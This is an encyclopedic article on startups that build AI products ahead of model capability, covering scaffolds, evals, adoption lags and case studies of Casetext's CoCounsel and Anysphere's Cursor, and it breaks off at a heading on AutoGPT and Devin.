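# Products built ahead of model capability by startups anticipating future models

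## What it means to build for a model that does not exist yet

Some startups build artificial intelligence products before any available model can do the product's main task reliably, because they expect a later model to do it. These models are large language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text that answer requests with text, computer code or other output. Training a leading model costs far more than most startups can spend, so they rent one from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. They write their own software and connect it to the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The supplier controls the model and replaces it from time to time with a better one. A *prepared product* is one whose interface, tools or customer base existed before a model could do the product's main task reliably.

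In April 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the investor Harry Stebbings in the 20VC podcast interview *Sam Altman & Brad Lightcap @ OpenAI* that startups could build on AI models in two ways. They could assume that the model would stay as it was and put "all these little things on top of it", or they could assume that models would keep improving at the same pace. In his opinion, 95 percent of the world should bet on the second assumption, although many startups had bet on the first. He warned companies whose products mainly made up for the weaknesses of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, that "we're going to steamroll you" if GPT-5 was as large an advance as GPT-4 had been.

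Engineering around a fault could be mundane work. Programs exchange data in strict formats such as JSON, and early language models often broke the format, so startups wrote extra code to correct the output. A partner at the startup accelerator Y Combinator observed in Lightcone Podcast's *Better AI Models, Better Startups* that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, kept to such formats better. Drawing on work with AI product teams, Allen Pike wrote in *Pushing the Frontier* (2024) that a company selling only a JSON formatter for model output was probably finished by then. The extra code had still been useful in 2023, when customers needed valid output that models often failed to produce on their own.

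Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, offered investors a test in the same interview as Altman: ask a company whether a 100-fold improvement in the model would excite it. Lightcap said that OpenAI could tell the two groups apart easily, because some companies kept asking when the next model would come out and whether they could try it first, and others never asked. Altman gave an example from that morning. A startup with an AI medical adviser had listed the measures on which the current model fell short, and the further businesses it could open if OpenAI raised them. (Pike credits the test to Greg Brockman, another OpenAI executive, but the transcript and The Decoder's *Sam Altman explains why OpenAI might steamroll your AI startup* both attribute it to Lightcap.)

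The test gives no unit for "100-fold", and a founder can pass it by being excited about a better model without having built anything that could use it. Lightcap and Altman also sell models, so they gain when customers design products that need the next release. Pike took that self-interest into account and still thought the risk to startups was real.

Y Combinator, which funds many young companies, gave founders advice based on the same idea. According to Pike, it often told them that it was acceptable if a product did not yet work well on current models, because a team already pushing against the limits of one model would be ready to make the best use of the next. On the Lightcone Podcast, the firm's partners said founders should know what they will build in anticipation of each announcement, because the company most likely to beat them is another startup with the same plan, rather than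 OpenAI or Google.

### Scaffolds, agents and early access

A model on its own takes in text and returns text. The *scaffold* is the software around it that feeds it context, gives it tools, checks its output and decides the next step. For example, when a programmer asks a coding product to fix a bug, the scaffold searches the project for the relevant files and adds them to the request. The model proposes a change. The scaffold applies it, runs the project's tests and, if one fails, sends the error message back to the model for another attempt. When the model itself chooses the actions in this loop and continues until the task is done, the product is an *agent*.

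Scaffolds affect results even with a strong model. In *Racing to Sustain Jevons' Paradox*, the investor Tomasz Tunguz reported in 2026 that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 87.2% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool, and 91.1% in Cursor, another company's code editor. The model failed about 30% less often in Cursor.

In practice, Altman's choice is about how much of this software to write. In April 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, called his approach "model maximalism" in the Lenny's Podcast episode *OpenAI's CPO on how AI changes must-have skills, moats, coding, startup playbooks*. OpenAI's product teams spent little time on scaffolding except to guard against errors they could not tolerate, because they expected a better model to remove the current limitations within about two months. If a product barely works because it is at the edge of what models can do, Weil's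 advice to outside developers was to "keep going because you're doing something right". Sherwin Wu, who leads engineering for OpenAI's API, still held this view in February 2026, saying that "models will eat your scaffolding for breakfast", according to the episode notes in StationLM's *Get every episode of Lenny's Podcast*.

The advice sounds the same, but the expected wait varies considerably. Weil spoke of two months. According to ayushjj's *Build for the model six months from now*, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, builds for the model six months ahead. In July 2024, Pike concluded from public hints about GPT-5 that the next very large advance would come around the end of 2025. A team facing that wait had to decide every week whether to improve one prompt by another 5% or polish the interface and wait, all while paying salaries.

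Weil also pointed out that a model that gets a task right 60% of the time calls for a very different product from one that gets it right 95% or 99.5% of the time. At 60%, the product might show the user several drafts to choose from. At 99.5%, it might act first and report afterwards. This complicates building early, because a company has to guess which of these products the future model will support, and a large improvement could leave it with review screens that nobody needs.

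The same percentages matter even more for agents, because errors accumulate over a long task. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and one uncorrected error ruins the result. The whole task then succeeds with probability *p*²⁰, which is about 36% for *p* = 0.95 and about 90% for *p* = 0.995. This is only a rough guide, because real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes. But it shows how a small improvement on each step can make a product that looked hopeless with one model useful with the next.

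With *early access*, a supplier shortens the wait for a few selected customers by letting them use a model before its public release. They can run their own tests, adjust their scaffolds and offer the model to users on the day it is announced. The eager companies Lightcap described were asking for early access.

### What a company can prepare

The most visible preparation is technical. A company can build a runtime, an environment where code written by the model can run safely, and tools that the model can operate through written commands, such as a web browser or a file editor. It can also build retrieval, which finds relevant passages in a large store of documents and adds them to the model's input. If these parts do not depend on the quirks of one model, the company can switch to a better model without rebuilding them. Garry Tan, Y Combinator's president, said on the Lightcone Podcast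 that a startup already using GPT-4 could "change one line of code" to switch to GPT-4o.

That example is an easy case, because the two models came from the same supplier and, according to another partner in the same episode, GPT-4o reasoned no better than GPT-4. A product needs little change when the new model has much the same abilities as the old one. The partners also discussed a harder case. Google's Gemini 1.5 could take in a million tokens (the word fragments that models process) at once, enough for several books, which raised the possibility that startups selling retrieval software had become unnecessary. The partners expected retrieval to survive, because founders had told them that the model sometimes failed to find a detail in its own long input, and because business customers wanted to control where sensitive data was stored and who could request it.

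Knowledge of the work is a different asset. It includes the steps a specialist takes, their order, the documents used, and tests of whether a result is good enough. AI developers call such tests evals, and Weil compared one to a quiz for a model. OpenAI used evals to help develop Deep Research, a tool that reads the web for up to half an hour and writes a report. The team wrote down questions the product should handle, along with excellent answers, turned them into evals, and trained the model while watching the scores. A startup that cannot train the model can still write evals and use them to find out, within hours of a new model's arrival, whether that model can do the job.

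Better models do not automatically come with this knowledge. Weil said on Lenny's Podcast that most of the world's data and processes are inside companies and governments, where models cannot train on them, and that a model has to learn them much as a new employee does in the first weeks. The Y Combinator partners pointed to PermitFlow, a startup that speeds up applications for construction permits. Its software has to handle many obscure special cases, and the partners found it hard to imagine OpenAI assigning engineers to the problem.

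Distribution, finally, means customers, their trust and the contracts that let a product into their business. Tan thought the company with the best distribution and a good enough product usually wins, even against a better product. Another partner said founders underestimate the human side of selling to businesses, where someone has to find the right buyer, listen to complaints and report them to the engineers. This work doesn't need the future model, but it does need something to sell. Altman's medical startup had an adviser that was already useful for some purposes, so it could start with the customers it could already help and widen the service later.

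### Model-market fit

Startup founders have long talked about product-market fit, the point at which a product meets a demand strong enough that customers seek it out. In *Model Market Fit*, Nicolas Bustamante (2026) argues that AI products must first have *model-market fit*, which means that current models can do the core task a market would pay for. Without it, a better interface or a larger sales force cannot make the product succeed, because the part customers want does not work. Once models can do the task, demand can grow very fast, and Bustamante gives legal work and coding as examples.

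A startup that builds for a future model usually depends on another company to supply the missing capability. It can hire engineers or rewrite its software, but it cannot bring forward the model's release or be sure that the release will happen. When Pike surveyed the field in July 2024, Anthropic had promised a larger model named Claude 3.5 Opus for later that year, but it never released the model. The supplier also sets the price and the terms of access. One of the Y Combinator partners worried that if a single company held the strongest model by some distance, every startup would depend on that company's goodwill. The danger is smaller when several suppliers have models of similar strength.

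On the forum Hacker News, a reader of Bustamante's essay objected that "model" is just another word for technology, which has always come in waves and been part of the product. The objection has some merit, but Weil's comparison with databases suggests why founders might want a separate term. He guessed that a database improves by perhaps 5% in two years, so a company can treat it as fixed, while AI models gain new abilities every few months. Another commenter, who had started building before models were good enough, said that some of the early work was thrown away and some became the foundation of the product, and that it was hard to predict which.

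### Two delays between a model and its users

A *capability jump* is a large improvement in what models can do that arrives with one release. In the 20VC interview, the OpenAI executives acknowledged that progress looked more sudden to outsiders than to staff, who watched each model improve gradually. Two lags must pass before a jump changes anyone's work. The *release-to-product lag* is the time from a model's public release to its availability in a given product. The *product-to-use lag* is the time from that availability to regular use by the product's customers.

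Suppose a company sells software for preparing customs declarations. A supplier releases a much better model on 1 March. The company finds in tests that it makes far fewer mistakes and switches it on for all customers on 4 March, so the release-to-product lag is three days. The freight firms that use the software first compare its declarations with those of their own staff, ask their insurers about liability and retrain their clerks. They begin to rely on the new version on 4 September, so the product-to-use lag is six months.

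Code, tests and early access mainly affect the first of these two periods. The second also depends on habits, budgets and trust. Even Altman was cautious about it, telling 20VC that however amazing a technology is, "societal inertia is just a big deal". Lightcap noted that large companies adopt software more slowly than individual users do. Prepared products therefore matter to a wider dispute about how quickly new AI capabilities spread.

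## Casetext: a legal assistant on sale before GPT-4 was public

Casetext, a legal research company in San Francisco, began selling a product that ran on GPT-4 before OpenAI released the model to the public. The product, CoCounsel, is an AI assistant that does research and document work for lawyers. Casetext launched it on 1 March 2023 and, according to Legal IT Insider's *Casetext unveils AI legal assistant*, could not say that day which version of OpenAI's technology it used. National Magazine's *Law's AI revolution is here* dates the release of GPT-4 to 14 March, 13 days after CoCounsel's launch.

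### Ten years of legal search

Jake Heller, a lawyer who had programmed since childhood, started Casetext in 2013 as a kind of Wikipedia for the law, in which lawyers would annotate court decisions for free. It failed because lawyers bill by the hour and had little time to give to a free website, Heller explained in Stanford Law School's *A Discussion with Casetext Co-Founders Jake Heller, JD ’10, and Pablo Arredondo*. The founders turned to software that could do some of the annotators' work. Their first commercial product used the cases cited in a lawyer's brief (the written argument for a court) to suggest others that the lawyer had missed.

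Casetext built its first language model for a narrower task, finding out whether a later court had overruled a case. Lawyers need to know this, but judges do not always use the word "overruled". In an early 2024 interview, Cognitive Revolution's *AI and the Practice of Law*, co-founder Pablo Arredondo recalled that in about 2018 Casetext used the methods of BERT, an early Google language model, to train its own version on American case law. The model picked out unusually worded passages for people to check. Casetext then used the same technique for Parallel Search, which finds cases by meaning. A query about a worker fired for not wearing a mask brought up cases about safety helmets.

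By 2022 Casetext had this search engine, a database of law and a map of which cases cited which. Heller told a podcast by the law firm Orrick that the company also had about 10,000 clients then, including 60 of the country's largest law firms. Its annual recurring revenue (ARR), or current subscription revenue as a yearly rate, was $15 million to $20 million and growing 80% a year.

Casetext already had the tools and customers, but it had not designed CoCounsel in advance and still had to build it. OpenAI had shown the company its earlier models, and each time the founders decided that lawyers could not use them. Arredondo needed about ten minutes to rule out GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-3.5 sounded somewhat like a lawyer to Heller, but it made things up. In a conversation quoted in Legal Current's *Podcast Highlights*, Heller later described the company's history as a long-term bet on AI that "got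 kind of lucky with the timing".

### First access and the change of direction

OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4 to Heller and Arredondo on 16 September 2022, according to Arredondo. That date was a Friday, which fits Heller's separate recollection in Lightcone's *Why Vertical LLM Agents Are The New $1 Billion SaaS Opportunities*. Thomson Reuters executives later put the first access in the first half of 2022, and National Magazine reported that OpenAI approached Casetext in October. Arredondo's date is the best of the three because he was in the room and remembered the day.

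The founders also gave several figures for how quickly they changed course. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Arredondo said both that they had "pivoted the entire company" within 12 hours and that it took 48. The non-disclosure agreement at first covered only the two founders, so the 12 hours can only refer to their own change of mind. Heller's 48 hours refers to his decision that weekend to move all of the roughly 120 employees to the new product. He had built a prototype by the time he told the staff, about a week and a half after first access. The show notes to The Slow Hunch's *Jake Heller (Co-founder & CEO of Casetext)* give a third figure, two weeks, without defining it. That is close to the time Heller needed to decide, build the prototype and tell everyone.

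Some employees resisted. The existing business was growing, and long-serving staff had seen Heller announce new directions before. He won many of them over by letting them watch customers react to the prototype on video calls.

The dates below follow the founders' interviews. Those marked "about" are estimates from intervals that Heller or Arredondo gave.

| Date | Event | Days since first access |
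|---|---|---|
| 16 September 2022 | OpenAI demonstrates GPT-4 to Heller and Arredondo | 0 |
| 18 September 2022 | Heller has decided to move the whole company to it | 2 |
| 19 September 2022 | Heller shows GPT-4 to his executives at a meeting planned for sales targets | 3 |
| About 27 September 2022 | The staff learn of the plan | About 11 |
| About 19 October 2022 | A small outside group begins to see the model in confidence | About 33 |
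| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 75 |
| 1 March 2023 | Casetext launches CoCounsel | 166 |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | 179 |

Building CoCounsel took 166 days, or about five and a half months. With the same building time but no early access, it would have appeared near the end of August 2023. Some of the firms that tried it in the autumn of 2022 did not know they were using GPT-4, so a few selected customers can work with a new model for months before the public knows it exists. This is relevant to whether a secret capability jump could reach users early.

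### How CoCounsel writes a research memo

Casetext could not just offer GPT-4 to lawyers as a chatbot. When Arredondo asked it about a case he had worked on, it gave a wrong answer so believable that he doubted his own memory. When he objected, it invented a web address as proof. Casetext's main defense against such inventions, which researchers call hallucinations, was retrieval. Its search engine found real decisions, and GPT-4 had to answer from their text.

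The team divided the product into "skills", each of which did one kind of legal task. To design a skill, they started from the finished document and asked how the best attorney in the world would produce it. Evan Shenkman, the chief knowledge officer of the law firm Fisher Phillips, tried the research skill during the beta test by asking what language Massachusetts law required in a job application. As Heller described the general method, such a question goes through these steps:

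1. The model turns the question into search queries, perhaps a dozen, some of them in a special search syntax.
2. The search engine runs the queries against databases of law, and each may return about 100 results.
3. The model reads the cases, statutes and regulations and takes notes on what bears on the question.
4. It compiles the notes into an outline.
5. It writes the memo, with citations to the original sources.

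The whole sequence could take one or two dozen prompts. Shenkman's memo took about five minutes and ran to 20 pages, according to ABA Journal's *How Fisher Phillips helped test and then implement Casetext's CoCounsel*. The memo opened with three main requirements and listed 28 cases, with background on matters such as the state's ban on requiring lie detector tests.

Heller's team wrote evals for every prompt, at first a few dozen and eventually thousands. For the first step above, an eval paired a lawyer's question with a set of good search queries. The team needed these tests because an instruction that fixed one mistake could easily cause another elsewhere. Heller gave 1,199 right answers out of 1,200 as an example of the score they wanted. If errors are independent and uncorrected, a chain of 24 prompts that are each right 95% of the time produces a correct result about 29% of the time.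 If each prompt is right 1,199 times out of 1,200, the chain produces a correct result about 98% of the time.

Heller also said that a prompt that passes even 100 tests will very probably handle the next 100,000 requests without a mistake. That is too optimistic. A prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing all 100 random tests, and would then get about 1,000 of the 100,000 requests wrong.

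Retrieval can keep a model from inventing cases, but a memo will still be incomplete if the search misses relevant ones. One CoCounsel memo, on debt collection law, cited only real cases. Nick Hafen, who heads legal technology education at Brigham Young University's law library, also asked CoCounsel how four jurisdictions treat "stub rent", the rent a bankrupt tenant owes for the rest of the month in which it files. He quickly found relevant cases that the memo had left out.

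Much of the remaining work had little to do with the model's intelligence. For example, lawyers sometimes print four pages on one sheet, and text-recognition software reads straight across them. Casetext had OpenAI remove content filters that blocked violent or racist material, because legal evidence often contains it. It used conventional software to check that quotations appeared in the cited case. The team also spent weeks getting GPT-4 to produce valid JSON, work that OpenAI later made unnecessary by adding a setting.

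A "trust team" of engineers and lawyers tried to make the product fail. They spent nearly 4,000 hours on more than 30,000 legal questions, according to the company's press release, *Casetext Unveils CoCounsel, the Groundbreaking AI Legal Assistant Powered by OpenAI Technology*, published by Legal IT Professionals. Casetext tested about 16 skills with customers and launched only a small fraction of them. It withdrew a skill for building timelines that users loved because the results were not reliable enough. Arredondo thought the company could probably have moved faster, so some of the 166 days were due to its choice to be cautious.

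### Early use

According to the same press release, more than 400 lawyers had already used CoCounsel more than 50,000 times in their daily work. That is about 125 uses each, but beta testers are likely to be more enthusiastic than most lawyers. Fisher Phillips gave its more than 500 attorneys access at launch. Its staff had met Casetext's developers at least weekly for months, so the firm had done much of its adjusting before GPT-4 was public. Later in 2023, Danielle Moore, a partner at the firm, told the ABA Journal that CoCounsel had been used on every case for about six months.

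Firms outside the test group started later. McGuireWoods (2023) announced on 22 August, 161 days after GPT-4's public release, that it would use CoCounsel. The firm may have decided earlier, and the announcement doesn't show how soon its lawyers used the product regularly.

ChatGPT probably increased demand for CoCounsel as much as Casetext's own preparations did. Heller had spent years pitching to lawyers who earned millions and saw no reason to change how they worked. After ChatGPT appeared, lawyers began calling him, even before CoCounsel was on sale. Two days after GPT-4's release, Arredondo told National Magazine that the waiting list was growing and that the people joining it were "not the early adopters". Small firms paid about $200 a month, which was high for legal software but low compared with a paralegal's salary.

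### Why Thomson Reuters paid $650 million

Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, began talks about two months after the launch. In June 2023 it agreed to buy Casetext for $650 million in cash, according to Orrick's *Thomson Reuters Acquires Legal AI Firm Casetext for $650 Million* (2023). Orrick advised Casetext on the sale and had been a beta customer. The price was 32 to 43 times the pre-pivot ARR that Heller gave.

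Investors asked Thomson Reuters executives on a call why the company had not built its own product instead of buying Casetext. The executives cited Casetext's head start with GPT-4, according to LawNext, a legal technology news site. David Wong, the chief product officer, said that Casetext had developed eight prompts for legal tasks and that Thomson Reuters had not begun work on several of them. When asked about Harvey, another legal startup with early access to GPT-4, the executives said that Casetext also had years of legal research data and knew how to combine it with the model. They expected to use that experience in tax, accounting and compliance products too. Steve Hasker, the chief executive, acknowledged that the purchase brought "limited initial revenue".

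The executives who made these arguments were defending a record price. But GPT-4 had been public for more than three months, and Thomson Reuters already had more legal data than Casetext, so it was paying largely for people who had learned to make the model work in law. Heller saw the sale as an alternative to raising $50 million or more from investors, one that would also give Casetext better content and access to nearly every legal customer. The purchase closed in August 2023.

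### The rebuild of 2026

CoCounsel started with a button for each skill, but within a year Casetext replaced the buttons with a chat window because it found that users preferred one. Arredondo said in 2024 that CoCounsel always adopted OpenAI's improvements after a lag, because a new model might be better in general but worse at what lawyers needed. Models that accepted longer documents had disappointed him because they missed details in the middle of the text, and he compared them to a boat that seats 100 people but sinks with more than ten aboard.

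The skills lasted longer. In August 2025 Thomson Reuters added a legal research agent that used Westlaw's own tools (LawNext, *Thomson Reuters Launches CoCounsel Legal with Agentic AI and Deep Research Capabilities*, 2025). By then the company was running into the limits of the original design. In *Rebuilding for the Agent Era* (2026), Hron, the chief technology officer, explained that the company had kept adding skills as customers' needs grew. Routing requests to the right skill became complicated, and users had to learn which skills existed and how to combine them.

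Thomson Reuters rebuilt the product from scratch with Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. The new version plans its own steps and chooses its tools. Matthew Heagerty, who had worked at Casetext before Thomson Reuters bought it, said in the company's *From capability to confidence* that this architecture "was not possible when CoCounsel first launched". The beta test opened on 20 April 2026, and Thomson Reuters (2026) announced general availability in the United States on 20 August. The original design had therefore been in use, with additions, for almost three and a half years.

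The rebuild removed much of the scaffold that specified how the model should do a task. Legal content, citation data and expert testing remained central. General release came four months after the beta, which suggests that some improvements are slow to deliver even with existing customers and data.

Thomson Reuters also made its tests harder. It had previously measured individual skills, and now it measured whether the system could finish a whole task, including tasks for which no skill existed. Hron reported that CoCounsel completed 76% of them. In March he wrote that one million users "now have access" to CoCounsel. The August announcement gave the same number for those who "now rely on" it. Neither statement includes the number of regular users.

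## Cursor: a code editor built to receive better models

Cursor is a code editor, a program used to read and write software. Four classmates from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Michael Truell, Sualeh Asif, Arvid Lunnemark and Aman Sanger, founded its maker, Anysphere, in 2022. They launched Cursor in March 2023, the same month OpenAI released GPT-4. Anysphere's founders expected better models from the beginning and designed their product to suit them, whereas Casetext changed an existing business after seeing GPT-4. SpaceX bought Anysphere in August 2026 and renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November.

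### From scaling laws to programming

In 2020 OpenAI researchers published papers on *scaling laws*, which describe how a language model's prediction errors shrink predictably as its developers add data and computing power. Truell, who became Anysphere's chief executive, said in a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Cursor Team*) that progress had looked likely at the time "even if we didn't have any more ideas". Sanger used to wear a T-shirt with the scaling-law charts and formulas on it.

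Scaling laws describe how well a model predicts text. A founder cannot use them to predict which jobs a future model will do, or when. The four founders first spent six months on AI for computer-aided design (CAD), the software mechanical engineers use to draw parts. Truell later called this "a bad idea", according to Founderboat's *Cursor CEO on Scaling Through 'Mayhem' and the Coming 'iPhone Moment'*. They had little understanding of how mechanical engineers work and could not find enough data, and expecting better models did not solve either problem.

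*Cursor* (Lekhi and Nguyen, 2025) dates the founders' return to programming to mid-2022. Truell remembered a stage in between, when they tried out small tools, including one for financial analysts who write code. Then, at the end of 2022, OpenAI gave them early access to GPT-4. The improvement persuaded them that "all of programming was going to flow through these models", and that this called for a new kind of programming environment. The two accounts are compatible if the founders returned to programming in the summer and decided to build a whole editor in the winter.

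### Why they copied a whole editor

Cursor's founders built it on a *fork* of VS Code, Microsoft's free editor. A fork is a copy of a program's source code that developers can modify as they like. It would have been easier to make a plug-in, an add-on to an editor that programmers already had. GitHub Copilot, introduced in 2021 by Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, was a plug-in for VS Code that suggested the next few lines as the user typed. But the makers of an editor decide what a plug-in can change. Truell expected AI to transform the whole activity of building software, so the founders did not want another company to limit how their product could look and behave.

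Many observers doubted that programmers would leave their usual editors. The founders had themselves given up Vim, an older editor, to use Copilot. Cursor also made the move easier because, as a fork of VS Code, it looked similar and could import a user's settings and extensions. But Anysphere has to keep merging Microsoft's updates into its own copy.

Early versions of Cursor completed code and answered questions in a chat panel. The Tab feature later predicted the programmer's next change, even if it was 18 lines further down, and moved there when the programmer pressed the Tab key. Programmers could also tell a model in plain English to rewrite a selected passage, and later several files at once. The agent worked through a whole task before presenting the result. At each stage the programmer could review the changes, with deleted lines in red and new ones in green.

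The dates below come from *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), *Cursor + SpaceXAI* (Wang, Bornstein and Casado, 2026), and Lekhi and Nguyen. Wang, Bornstein and Casado are partners at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invested in Anysphere.

| Date | What users received | Months after launch |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Cursor, with completion and chat | 0 |
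| March 2024 | First version of the Tab model | 12 |
| Mid-2024 | Editing of several files through conversation | About 16 |
| November 2024 | The agent, as an option | 20 |
| February 2025 | The agent, as the default | 23 |
| October 2025 | A redesign for several agents working in parallel | 31 |
| April 2026 | A workspace that no longer looked much like an editor | 37 |

Early users waited 20 months for an agent. Anysphere had prepared by keeping control over the editor, which let it add features once models could support them. It had not built an agent in advance. Asif said the team tried several times to have a model edit code before it worked well enough. He hoped that a tenth of the "crazy ideas" inspired by each new kind of model would turn into something useful, so the company expected to throw away most of its experiments.

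Growth was also slow at first. Truell's launch post on Hacker News drew 11 comments, and Cursor remained a niche product for much of 2023. Demand took off in 2024, before the agent existed, so completion and editing were already worth paying for.

### The model selector

Cursor's users choose a model from a menu called the *model selector*. In September 2025 it offered 33 models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. Users could also let an automatic setting choose, which generally sent quick jobs to fast models and harder jobs to more capable ones.

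Much of Cursor's scaffold works with any model the user can select. Its retrieval system, for example, splits a project's code into segments and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When the user makes a request, Cursor converts that too, finds the segments with the most similar numbers and gives them to the selected model. It keeps a compact record of every file's contents, so after an edit it reprocesses only the files that changed.

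A model selector can let an editor offer a new model on the day it is released. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that xAI's Grok 4.5 became available in Cursor on 8 July 2026, the day of its release, on all plans except in the European Union. This case was unusually favorable because Anysphere had helped to train the model.

A better model from OpenAI or Anthropic does not improve Tab, which has to respond between keystrokes and so runs on small models that Anysphere trained for it. Cursor also depends on its suppliers' computing capacity. Truell estimated that Cursor accounted for a "really high double-digit percent" of its suppliers' API revenue. To keep the service stable, the company bought access to Anthropic's Sonnet models from several cloud providers and resellers. If a far better model appeared and most users selected it on the first day, its supplier might not have enough computers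 to serve them.

### What happened to output

When Anysphere made the agent the default in February 2025, existing Cursor users got a more capable mode without having to look for it. Suproteem Sarkar, an assistant professor at the University of Chicago, studied the effect in 2025 using data from tens of thousands of developers. Schulz summarized the results in *The productivity impact of coding agents* on Cursor's website.

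Sarkar compared organizations that had used Cursor before the agent came out with others that did not use Cursor during the study. The study measured how often each group merged pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes, into its projects. After the agent became the default, the first group's rate of merged pull requests rose 39% relative to the trend in the second. Developers did not reverse significantly more of these changes later. The average pull request did not change significantly in size, so developers were probably not just dividing the same work into smaller pieces.

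According to LeadDev, the usage data covered 1,000 organizations, but the 39% increase comes from comparing 24 that used Cursor with eight that did not. With only eight organizations for comparison, one unusual company could noticeably affect the result. Any better model that reached Cursor in the same months would also have contributed to the increase, so the new default may not account for all of it.

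In Sarkar's data, developers accepted the agent's code about 6% more often for each standard deviation of additional experience, while junior developers were more likely to accept suggestions from Tab. Schulz had expected beginners to rely on the agent most. Two of his explanations are that experienced developers are better at judging code they did not write and that they give the agent better-defined tasks. Either would mean that people need some skill to benefit from an agent, even when they already have access to one.

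He and colleagues studied public software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Cursor lets a project include a file of instructions for the AI, and the researchers used the date of the first such file as the date the project adopted Cursor. They found 806 adopting projects with at least ten stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, and matched them with 1,380 projects that had a similar history but never adopted Cursor. Half of the adopting projects had three contributors or fewer.

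The researchers used a *difference-in-differences* design, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. From project-months without Cursor, they estimated what each adopting project would have produced if it had not adopted. The effect in a given month is then *Y* − *Ŷ*(0), where *Y* is the observed output and *Ŷ*(0) is that estimate. They averaged this difference over all months after adoption, with these results:

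- Lines of code added rose by 28.6%.
- The number of commits, or saved sets of changes, rose by 2.6%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.
- Warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 30.3%.
- Code complexity, a measure of how hard the code is to understand, rose by 41.6%.

Lines added rose only briefly, which the average does not show. In the first month projects added three to five times as many lines as expected, but after two months the gain was gone, while the warnings and the complexity remained. Complex code slows later work, but the researchers estimate that complexity would have to increase about threefold to cancel the whole benefit of Cursor, far more than it did. They think many developers also became frustrated and stopped using the tool. Output stayed higher in the months when developers were still updating their Cursor files, which supports this explanation.

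The two studies are compatible. Sarkar's companies already used Cursor and paid people to review code, while volunteers on a small project can try a new tool for a weekend and drop it. Lines of code are also a poor measure of finished work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, three generations of AI coding tools together raised commits by 180% but the number of projects by only 50%. Wang and colleagues relay a similar experience from a large company, where reviewers could not keep up after output rose with Cursor from about 150,000 lines of code a week to 800,000.

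Neither Sarkar's first study nor the one by He and colleagues isolates the effect of a better model. Sarkar's second study, with Anysphere, comes closer. It covered 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026, during which Anthropic released Opus 4.5 and OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Melas-Kyriazi's *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* reports that developers at first used the better models for more tasks of the same difficulty, and began giving them more complex tasks only after four to six weeks. Over the whole period, simple requests rose by 22% and complex ones by 68%.

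That delay is part of the product-to-use lag. The better models were already available, but users needed time to discover what the models could do, and companies needed time to reorganize work around them. Most of the growth in complex requests came in the last six weeks of the study, about two months or more after Opus 4.5 was released in November 2025. For many companies the lag was probably longer than six weeks. The study had no comparison group, so some of the growth may reflect a general increase in AI use.

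Usage also varies widely between individual users. An agent can hand part of a task to helpers called subagents. According to Cursor's usage data, 81% of its heaviest users worked with subagents on 29 June 2026, compared with 15% of typical users.

### Competition from the suppliers

Anysphere's annual recurring revenue was $300 million two years after launch, according to Lenny's Newsletter's *The rise of Cursor*. But from early 2025 its suppliers were also its competitors. Anthropic launched Claude Code, an agent that did not need an editor, and OpenAI had a similar tool, Codex. When models improved again at the end of 2025, programmers could leave more work to an agent without watching each change. This threatened both of Anysphere's early choices. An editor is less important to someone who rarely edits code, and a menu of models is less useful if one or two suppliers are clearly ahead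 and sell their own tools at a subsidized price.

The company responded by training more capable models itself, which it had not originally planned to do. It released Composer, its first model for agent work, in October 2025. On 5 January 2026 Truell told the staff that Anysphere had to build a coding model as good as the best in the world, and he told them to cancel all unnecessary meetings. Composer 1.5 followed in February and Composer 2 five weeks later. For Composer 2, Anysphere started with Kimi 2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and gave it extensive further training for coding. Wang and colleagues consider these models competitive with those of the leading laboratories, but their firm had invested in Anysphere.

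Anysphere had plenty of data on how programmers work but too little computing power. SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI earlier in 2026, had large data centers but was behind in coding. In April, SpaceX obtained the right to buy Anysphere for $60 billion. If it didn't buy the company, it would pay $1.5 billion in cash and provide $8.5 billion worth of computing. Musk confirmed the purchase in June, and it closed on 14 August.

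By then large customers had replaced individual programmers as the main source of income. Businesses provided almost 80% of revenue, up from less than 20% at the beginning of 2025. Cursor brought in $608 million in the 48 days from the closing date to the end of September, according to a SpaceX filing cited in 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), a Chinese news report. That is a rate of about $4.6 billion a year.

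### After the purchase

The acquisition by SpaceX soon put Cursor's model selector at risk. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, dated 28 August, announced that OpenAI intended to stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would provide no future models before then. OpenAI doubted that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, since Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated them. It also said that the capabilities of its upcoming model, Astra, gave it more responsibility for how customers used the model. A large jump in capability can therefore give a supplier a reason to withhold its new model from a product that is ready for it.

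OpenAI extended the deadline and then reversed its decision. Under an agreement announced on 2 December, its GPT-6 models will stay in the product and more developers will get access to Astra, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Reverses Course and Keeps Its Models in SpaceX's Grok Build*.

Grok Build was originally the name of a coding agent that xAI introduced in May 2026. That agent is still available as a companion tool for the terminal, but it now runs on Cursor's scaffold, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). SpaceX also rewrote the window in which users manage their agents. A small team expected this to take months but finished in a few weeks using the product's own agents. The window no longer depends on the internals of VS Code, which the founders had copied to have a place for future models. Customers who want to edit code by hand can still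 use the old editor.

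## AutoGPT and Devin: agents launched before models could run them

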